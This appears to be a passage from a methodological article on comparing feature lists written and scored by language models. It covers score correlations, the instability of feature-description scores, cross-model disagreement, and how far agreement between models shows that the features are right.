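To measure agreement in feature values, a researcher applies both features to the same items and correlates the results. If item *i* scores $x_i$ on one feature and $y_i$ on the other, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

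Suppose Model A and Model B each score six essays from 0 to 10 on features from their own lists (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Essay 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: use of evidence | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B: use of evidence | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| A: clear thesis | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B: clear thesis | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| A: vocabulary range | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
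| B: counterarguments | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The two "use of evidence" features have a correlation of 0.94, so the teacher could use either, but the two "clear thesis" features have a correlation of only 0.06, so one model's score is almost useless for predicting the other's. This could easily happen if the models use different criteria for a clear thesis.

The sign of the correlation also shows whether two features run in the same direction, which embeddings mostly don't capture. "Grammar errors" and "grammatical accuracy" should have a strongly negative correlation, and the researcher can reverse the scores for one of them. Correlation doesn't measure how strict each model is overall, though. If Model B added two points to every essay's score, *r* wouldn't change, but more essays would reach a pass mark of 6. A researcher who needs the actual scores should compare their averages too.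 For features that are either present or absent, Cohen's kappa works better.

### Four combinations of wording and values

| Wording | Values | Example from the table | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | both "use of evidence" features | 0.94 |
| same | different | both "clear thesis" features | 0.06 |
| different | same | A's "vocabulary range" and B's "counterarguments" | 0.91 |
| different | different | A's "vocabulary range" and B's "clear thesis" | 0.10 |

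A similarity score for the names gives the right answer in the first and last rows. In the second row, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the two models' features pick out different things.

The third row is harder to interpret. Vocabulary and counterarguments are different properties, but the strongest writers in this class happen to be good at both, so a teacher who has one of the two scores for these six essays would learn little from the other. That might not be true in another class.

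Real lists can contain a lot of this overlap. Arnaudo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only a description of the task and asked which features make an argument persuasive, and it listed 16. GPT-5.4 mini then scored those features in real exchanges from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The 16 sets of scores had a participation ratio of about four, meaning they varied about as much as four unrelated features would. The ratio is 16 when 16 features are uncorrelated and 1 when they all rise and fall together. Another 16 features, discovered by comparing exchanges, varied like six to eight unrelated ones, depending on how the model scored them.

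Internal features provide an even clearer case, because one feature can receive several descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model describe the same feature of Pythia-160M using texts from different collections. The description was about bacterial species and infection when the texts came from the general web, and about computer viruses when they were computer code.

### Near-identical descriptions with unstable scores

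Van der Ben and colleagues also tested whether similar descriptions get similar scores. They used features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. For each feature, they varied one of four things:

- the collection of texts: two of general web text, one of Wikipedia articles and one of code
- the random sample of texts on which the feature is active (five samples)
- the model that writes the description, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
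- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

Gemini Flash scored every description. In the main test, called simulation, Gemini predicted the feature's activity from the description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The table shows how similar the descriptions were and how consistent their simulation scores were, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Consistency is again measured by the intraclass correlation.

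| What changed | Mean cosine | Mean BERTScore | Consistency of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| collection of texts | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| sample of texts | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| describing model | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| wording | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Descriptions stayed more similar when the sample changed than when the describing model changed, but their scores were far less consistent. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the similarity of descriptions can't be used to judge whether their scores are stable.

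Their most striking example is a Pythia feature for algebra. Its five descriptions, one per sample, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.964. Three of them are printed identically as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Those three scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, and the other two scored 0.50 and −0.18. On an easier test, where Gemini only had to pick out the texts on which the feature was active, all five scored 0.65.

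Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the descriptions barely changed and so can't have caused the swings. They attribute the noise to the texts used for testing. The paraphrase results support them, since reworded descriptions scored on the same test texts had consistent simulation scores. So do the average scores for each sample:

| Mean simulation score | Sample 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
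| the algebra feature | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| all Pythia features | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| all Apertus features | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages for two different models rise and fall together, and the algebra feature roughly follows them. Something shared by all the features in a sample, perhaps the way the random seed selected texts, probably moved the scores. That doesn't explain the fuzzing test, in which Gemini judged whether marked words fitted the description, because paraphrases scored inconsistently there even on the same texts (0.24 and 0.27).

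All five algebra descriptions were of the same internal feature, and the unstable number measured how well each one predicted that feature's activity on particular texts. These results therefore don't show that similar descriptions pick out different things, or that the cosine of 0.964 was wrong. A researcher could test whether the five descriptions pick out the same texts by having Gemini apply all of them to one set of texts and correlating its predictions.

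The claim that similarity "remained high" should also be read cautiously, because both scores fall in a narrow range. One Apertus feature received four descriptions, about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions, and assembly code. These have almost nothing in common, but their mean cosine was 0.81 and their mean BERTScore was 0.84, close to the averages in the table's first row. Many descriptions from different collections may therefore have been quite different. The near-identical cases are much better evidence that a description's score can change even when the description stays nearly the same.

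The practical worry for van der Ben and colleagues was that researchers use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, their breakdown attributes 50% of the variance to the sample, 38% to the collection, and only 2% to the type of autoencoder. (Elsewhere the paper puts the sample's share at 59%.)

### Planted properties in cover letters

With real data, nobody knows in advance which properties a list should contain. Arnaudo and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 200 cover letters for a real Google job in security engineering and planting 18 known properties in them, 16 of which counted as targets. Some properties were graded, such as three, five or seven years of experience, and others were present or absent, such as knowledge of Python. The properties were nearly uncorrelated, so a feature that followed one was unlikely to follow another by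 accident.

The table shows how many of the 16 properties had a feature that tracked them in the letters' scores, and how many had one that also had a similar name. "Averaged" means that each letter's score is the average of scores from several models given slightly different prompts.

| Method | Properties tracked | Tracked by a feature with a fitting name | Features that track exactly one property |
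|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise comparisons and statistical model | 100% | 100% | 16 of 21 |
| one model reads every letter | 81.2% | 81.2% | 13 of 21 |
| same, averaged | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 of 21 |
| several models read samples, lists merged | 75.0% | 68.8% | 11 of 23 |
| same, averaged | 75.0% | 68.8% | 11 of 23 |
| pairwise features, scored by a model | 93.8% | 87.5% | 13 of 32 |
| same, averaged | 100% | 100% | 14 of 32 |
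| reliable pairwise features, scored by a model | 93.8% | 93.8% | 14 of 21 |
| same, averaged | 100% | 100% | 14 of 21 |

The two rates never differ by more than one property out of 16. When a method found a feature that tracked a property, it nearly always found one with a sensible name too.

But the comparison covers only mismatches where the values are right and the name is wrong. A feature called "years of experience" whose scores had nothing to do with experience would not raise either rate. Such a feature is more worrying for anyone who compares lists by their descriptions, because a similarity score would count it as a match.

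The averaged rows show that noise alone can cause this. The sixth and seventh rows have the same 32 features with the same names, and differ only in scoring. Averaging raised the number of properties tracked from 15 to 16, and the number tracked under a fitting name from 14 to 16. The mean correlation between properties and their best features rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The model that read every letter tracked only 13 properties even with averaging, and Arnaudo and colleagues conclude that it never discovered the other three.

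Cover letters are also an easy test, because a planted property such as a PhD is stated outright. Names and values can diverge more when a feature requires judgment, as "clear thesis" does.

### Seven models, one definition each time

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models, each from a different company, the same 1,946 texts, which were managers' answers to analysts' questions on the earnings calls of large US companies. Every model received the same definition, scale and instructions for each of 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture. Because each feature was described identically, the models could disagree only in the values they assigned.

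| Measure | Mean rank correlation between models | Share of variance from differences between calls that the models agree on |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 0.85 | 74% |
| integrity | 0.32 | 13% |
| specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% |
| average of all 13 | 0.52 | 34% |

If two models' lists both contained "integrity" with this definition, the descriptions would get a perfect score on any similarity measure, but the models would still rank companies' calls quite differently.

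On average, another 33% of the variance came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others. The remaining 32% came from models scoring particular calls differently. Rank correlation ignores general differences in strictness, which is why it can average 0.52 when only about a third of the variance reflects agreement between the models.

The models agreed least on the specificity ratio, for which they had to count specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected such an explicit rule to produce the most agreement. The low correlation may reflect poor counting more than different ideas of what is specific, because the texts average about 3,900 words and the models had to count hundreds of items without tools. One of the other measures was a broader judgment of specificity, without the counting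 rule.

The models' sentiment scores agreed well, but their written justifications for those scores had an average similarity of only 0.69. In other cases, two models cited the same aspect of a text but drew opposite conclusions from it. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify reliable scores, since agreement was no higher when both models were confident.

These differences can change a study's conclusions. Boustanifar and Mansouri used each model's scores in turn to explain how share prices moved when companies announced their earnings. For sentiment and uncertainty, the relationship had the same direction with every model, though its size varied by up to 60%. For some other measures, even the direction depended on the model.

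Averaging the scores from all seven models made the rankings reliable by a common standard (0.80) for ten of the 13 measures, but made the score levels reliable for only five. These were inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

### Removing matched internal features

An internal feature's values are its activity on each input. Researchers can also test what the feature does by removing it and seeing how the model's output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies this test to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It matches features by direction between sparse autoencoders that differ in their random seed. It then removes a feature and its match separately from the image model and compares the two changes in output on the same 500 images.

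If $\delta_A$ is the change in output from removing the feature and $\delta_B$ is the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_B - \delta_A \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_A \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over the images. The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match that has exactly the right effect but at half the strength only just passes.

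| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Pairs that pass when both cosines exceed 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Pairs that pass when the matches are shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row uses Paulo and Belrose's standard, which requires both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors to be close. In DINOv2's layer 6, about two in five of the pairs that met this standard failed the output test. No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the passes weren't due to a lenient test.

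One check separates direction from activity by copying an autoencoder, keeping every decoder vector, and moving the encoder vectors to different features. Each feature in the copy then has a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its match but is active on different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs passed.

The output test is expensive because the rest of the model has to run again for every feature removed. A cheaper rule compares what the two features add at the layer where they sit. Its error is

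$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine of the two directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activity across the images, and *r* is the strength of the match's activity relative to the original's. With the same direction and strength, the error is 2 − 2ρ, so the activity cosine must be at least 0.875 for the pair to pass at 0.25. The rule correctly predicted the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86.

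Agreement in both activity and direction is a very good but imperfect guide to whether two features have the same effect. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images. All these results come from image models, so the pass rates may be quite different for language models.

### Cost, choice of items and choice of scorer

Comparing values has two manageable drawbacks. It takes more work than comparing descriptions, and the result depends on which items a researcher picks and which model scores them.

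The cost is often small. In the cover-letter experiment, GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters and proposed 21 features, and GPT-5.4 mini scored every letter on all of them, for $0.26 in total. Each feature is scored only once per essay, so two lists of 20 features require 40 scores per essay. The researcher can then calculate all 400 correlations between the lists from those scores.

A few dozen items can be enough for a rough answer. If the measured correlation is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.03 to 0.98 with six essays, 0.67 to 0.88 with 50, and 0.74 to 0.84 with 200. (These figures assume roughly normal scores.)

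The choice of items matters more. If the essays all come from one advanced class and vary half as much as essays in general, a correlation of 0.80 can fall to about 0.55, even though the features haven't changed. A narrow collection can also raise a correlation, as in the class whose best writers were good at both vocabulary and counterarguments. The researcher should use items like those the features will be applied to and add some that could separate the features, such as essays with plain vocabulary and strong replies to objections.

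Comparing descriptions doesn't avoid this dependence, because the descriptions came from particular items. An example is the Apertus feature that seemed to be about titles in one collection and assembly code in another. Some features can't be compared across all four collections. Van der Ben and colleagues found 258 Pythia features that were active in at least one collection, but only 190 of them were active in all four.

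The choice of scorer determines what the correlation measures. When one model applies both definitions, any difference comes mainly from the definitions. When each model applies its own, the difference could come from the definitions or from how the models apply them. Running both comparisons, and also having both models apply the same definition, can separate the two causes. In this invented example, the models' own scores look equally discordant in both cases:

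| Correlation between scores for "clear thesis" | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| each model applies its own definition | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| one model applies both definitions | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| both models apply one definition | 0.35 | 0.85 |

In case 1, the definitions are nearly interchangeable, but the models apply them differently. In case 2, the models have written different definitions, though they apply any given definition in much the same way.

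Using one scorer is also risky, because a model may give high scores on every feature to an essay it rates highly overall. In the table of six essays, Model A's scores for "clear thesis" and "vocabulary range" have a correlation of 0.97. The same students may be good at both, or Model A's scores may mostly reflect its overall rating of each essay. Correlations between feature values therefore need a baseline from mismatched features, just as comparisons of descriptions do. If unrelated features scored by the same model typically correlate at 0.70, then a correlation of 0.75 between two "clear thesis" features is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

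## Whether agreement between models shows that the features are right

When several models produce similar feature lists, readers usually take it as a reason to trust the features. Studies rarely spell out the argument behind this, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. The models produced their lists independently.
2. The similarity measure is high only when the lists really contain the same features.
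3. Independent sources seldom make the same mistake.
4. So features that appear on several lists probably matter.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers who report the same number plate after an accident. The strangers haven't spoken to each other, and there are so many possible plates that two wrong reports would almost never match. Language models have much more in common than two strangers do, and some wrong features are far more likely to turn up than others, so two models' lists can match on a feature that is wrong.

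### How much a second mention adds

Suppose that 20 of 40 plausible essay features matter to essay quality, and that a model names each of those 20 with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.4 (the numbers are invented). On average, Model A's list then contains 16 features that matter and 8 that don't. A feature on the list has a 16/24, or 0.67, chance of mattering, compared with 0.50 for a feature picked at random from the 40.

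If Model B's list is independent of Model A's, it includes on average 80% of the 16 features that matter and 40% of the 8 that don't. The lists then share 12.8 features that matter and 3.2 that don't, so a shared feature has a 0.80 chance of mattering. But if Model B's list is always identical to Model A's, the shared features are Model A's whole list, and the chance is still 0.67.

Models can also be partly dependent. In the next table, "half dependent" means that Model B's choices match Model A's on a random half of the features and are independent on the rest.

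| Share of candidate features that matter | One mention | Two, independent | Two, half dependent | Two, fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

If the second model is half dependent on the first, its agreement adds less than half as much evidence as an independent model's would. And if few candidate features matter, a feature that two models list independently is still probably irrelevant.

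Two good models will agree a lot simply because both are right, which is harmless, but shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence that a feature matters. If the models choose independently among the features that matter but name the same irrelevant ones, their lists share on average 12.8 features that matter and 8 that don't. The chance that a shared feature matters is then 0.62, which is lower than for a feature taken from one model's list.

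Using a more accurate model can also help more than adding a second one. If Model A named only 10% of the irrelevant features, a feature on its list would have a 0.89 chance of being relevant, even without a second model.

### Models often make the same mistakes

In a study like the one by Levy and colleagues, the models work independently in the sense that none of them receives the others' output, so they can't copy each other. But they may have been trained on much of the same text, and they receive the same prompt and data.

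Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. They used published answers from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

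The random baseline is a little too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even two models with no shared training would often choose the same one. But a shared mistake weakens the argument from agreement about as much whether it comes from shared training or from a plausible wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to judging essays. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, so an odd human rating looks like an error that both models share.

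More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, the score is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not just their top answers.)

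Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The score rose clearly with accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. A model asked to pick the best of several feature lists might have the same bias.

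Both studies cover models from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, today's models share a larger proportion of their mistakes. But they also make fewer mistakes, so a feature that two of them name could still be more likely to matter than one that two models named in 2025.

### Open-ended answers and false matches

A feature list leaves room for many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question does. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a slogan for a product, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. For pairs of different models, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

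Unrelated texts are too lenient a baseline here, as they are for feature descriptions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to separate the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The lower end of the range between models is therefore about what answers expressing different ideas would score.

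Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs. But Jiang and colleagues computed the 61% from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about agreement between models.

The better evidence that models converge comes from labeled answers rather than embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics would probably show less convergence. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply reflect how people write. (Schaeffer and colleagues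 tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.) Similarly, "clear thesis" could be a feature that any model would name when grading essays, because so much advice about essays mentions it.

False matches also weaken the argument directly. In the example with 40 essay features and two independent models, the chance that a matched feature matters falls from 0.80 to 0.76 if, when Model B hasn't named a feature, something else on its list passes the cut-off 20% of the time. If five features on Model B's list each have a 20% chance of passing, it falls to 0.70, and a match with Model B adds almost no evidence that the feature matters.

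### Models that agree less than people do

Models do not always agree closely. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether each of 567 descriptions of rituals mentioned six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching in unison. The average kappa between two models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between two human coders.

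Some of this gap comes from the choice of models. Two of the seven were very small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the smaller one marked the behaviours as present almost every time. If its kappa with each of the other six models was about zero, the remaining 15 pairs would average 0.32. Another model, Perplexity Sonar, received only the ritual's name and details of the source, not the description. The gap is probably still too large for these problems to explain all of it.

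The result also doesn't show that the models' errors were independent. Most of the models tended to report behaviours that weren't there, while the human coders tended to miss behaviours that were. The models also worked with six fixed features, so the low kappa reflects how they applied those features, not which features they would have named.

### Asking for features without the data

A simple control can show how much of the agreement comes from what the models already expected. The researcher describes the task to each model, asks for a feature list without showing any data, and compares these lists in the same way as the real ones. In this invented example, the real lists agree equally well in both cases:

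| Share of features in common | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both models read the essays | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| neither model read the essays | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In case 1, the models would have agreed nearly as much without the essays, but in case 2, most of the agreement depends on them.

If models agree highly without seeing the essays, then agreement between the lists they write after reading them can't confirm that the features came from these particular essays. The features could still be right, since an experienced teacher also knows that a clear thesis matters before opening the first essay.

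The most informative features are those that both models list only after reading the data. Suppose 20% of the features that neither model listed beforehand matter, and that after reading the data each model lists 40% of those that matter and 5% of those that don't. A feature then has a 0.67 chance of mattering if one model lists it, and a 0.94 chance if a second model independently lists it too.

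Arnaudo and colleagues ran part of this control in October 2026, when they had GPT-5.4 list its 16 features for the ChangeMyView debates from a description of the task alone. They tested that list and several others by predicting which of two replies had changed the original poster's mind, using 400 pairs for training and 800 for testing. GPT-5.4 mini scored the replies on the features in each model-written list.

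| List | Features | Correct predictions out of 800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| designed by hand by Tan and colleagues in 2016 | 3,205 | 510 | 63.8% |
| discovered by comparing exchanges | 29 | 501 | 62.6% |
| the most reliable of those 29 | 16 | 497 | 62.1% |
| named without data | 16 | 490 | 61.3% |
| named after reading 752 pairs of replies | 42 | 479 | 59.9% |
| reply length alone | 1 | 474 | 59.3% |

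The 16 features named without data got only seven fewer pairs of replies right than the 16 reliable discovered ones. Each accuracy has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so the differences between these lists could easily be due to chance. The discovered features overlapped less with one another, but this hardly improved the predictions. When GPT-5.4 mini scored exchanges by comparing them in pairs instead of one at a time, the discovered list got only three more pairs of replies right.

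Counting the words in a reply does nearly as well as any of the lists, so this test can't show which list is right. It does show that a sensible, moderately predictive list doesn't prove that a model learned anything from the data.

The names are revealing too. Several features on the no-data list have close counterparts among the discovered ones:

| Named without data | Discovered from data | Persuasive reply scored higher on the discovered feature |
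|---|---|---|
| Concrete Specificity | Concrete illustration | 60% of pairs |
| Nuance and Balance | Qualified rebuttal | 60% |
| Evidence Strength | Challenger evidentiary support | 58% |
| Consequence Salience | Practical consequences and feasibility | 56% |
| Respectful Tone | Confrontational tone (the opposite) | 49% |

The first two discovered features had the strongest links with persuasion of all 29, and GPT-5.4 could name something close to both without reading any of the exchanges. The use of counterexamples (58%) and analogies (57%) has no clear counterpart on the no-data list, so if a second model also discovered those, that would be better evidence that the features are right.

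Tone is an example of a feature that independent sources could all be wrong about. Most people would expect a respectful reply to be more persuasive, and most models would presumably predict the same. But in these debates, confrontational replies did about as well as other replies, and the small difference could be chance. If five models all listed tone, their agreement would mostly show that the idea is plausible.

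GPT-5.4 named the features in all the model-written lists, so the experiment doesn't show how much agreement between different models would remain after the control. "Without data" means only that the prompt contained no data. GPT-5.4's training data probably included a great deal of writing about persuasion, and perhaps some of the forum itself.

### Comparing with the features people use

Agreement with people is stronger evidence than agreement with another model if people make different mistakes from models. In the essay-grading experiment with four judges, the total scores built from each judge's features had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 with human grades. This is good evidence that the judges' overall verdicts were sensible, but weaker evidence for any single feature, because a total can track human grades even if some of its features are irrelevant.

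Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for measurable properties, such as readability, that correlate with the scores people and GPT models give to summaries. A correlation doesn't show that the people or models used the property when scoring. For example, summaries with longer sentences might get lower scores only because they tend to be poor for other reasons.

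Sadeghi and colleagues also report that telling GPT models to use the metrics associated with human scores brought the models' judgments closer to people's. That could be useful for grading, but once a researcher has told a model which features people use, its agreement with people is no longer independent evidence for those features.

### What low agreement can show

Low agreement is often more informative than high agreement. If two models' lists differ much more than repeated lists from one model do, any conclusion based on a single list depends on which model the researcher chose. Disagreement about a single feature is also informative. In the 40-feature example, Model A names on average 8 features that Model B leaves out, and only 3.2 of them matter. A feature that only one of two independent models names therefore has a 0.40 chance of mattering, which is lower than before either model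 gave an answer.

Agreement between models is a stricter check when the models come from different families. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy pick the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a developer and base architecture, and about 40% if they share neither. Even 40% is three times the random rate of 13%. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about two percentage points.

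Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand.

Researchers can also vary the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling metaphors, or for ones other models wouldn't choose, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, not counting answers they couldn't classify. This carries some risk for feature lists, because a model that tries to be original may leave out the thesis.

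### When several lists are equally good

Two models can also disagree without either being wrong, because the text or the instructions sometimes allow more than one reading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders classify 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, all but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

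The models also disagreed about the same texts as the humans did. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all the models gave the same answer, to 0.5, when they were evenly split. In those seven studies, disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they were not. A score of 0.250 is roughly what two dissenters among the 13 models would produce.

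Nakamura and colleagues wrote more explicit rules for one study with an unclear codebook and classified the same texts again. Agreement among the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. These coders were the paper's three authors, who had already seen the texts, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. But agreement between most of the newer models and the humans also rose, which familiarity can't explain as easily. So when models produce different feature lists, it is worth checking whether the request was clear before attributing the difference to the models.

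Even when the request is clear, one dataset can support several good lists. If larger houses nearly always have more rooms, one model might list floor area and another the number of rooms, and both lists would predict prices well. In a real example, the ChangeMyView lists of 16, 29 and 3,205 features differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points.

A researcher can often tell whether two lists are alternative descriptions of the same thing by combining them. Suppose predictions from each list alone correlate at 0.70 with the grades of new essays. If predictions from both lists together reach only 0.71, the lists probably describe much the same differences between essays in different terms. If they reach 0.80, each list contains useful information that the other lacks.
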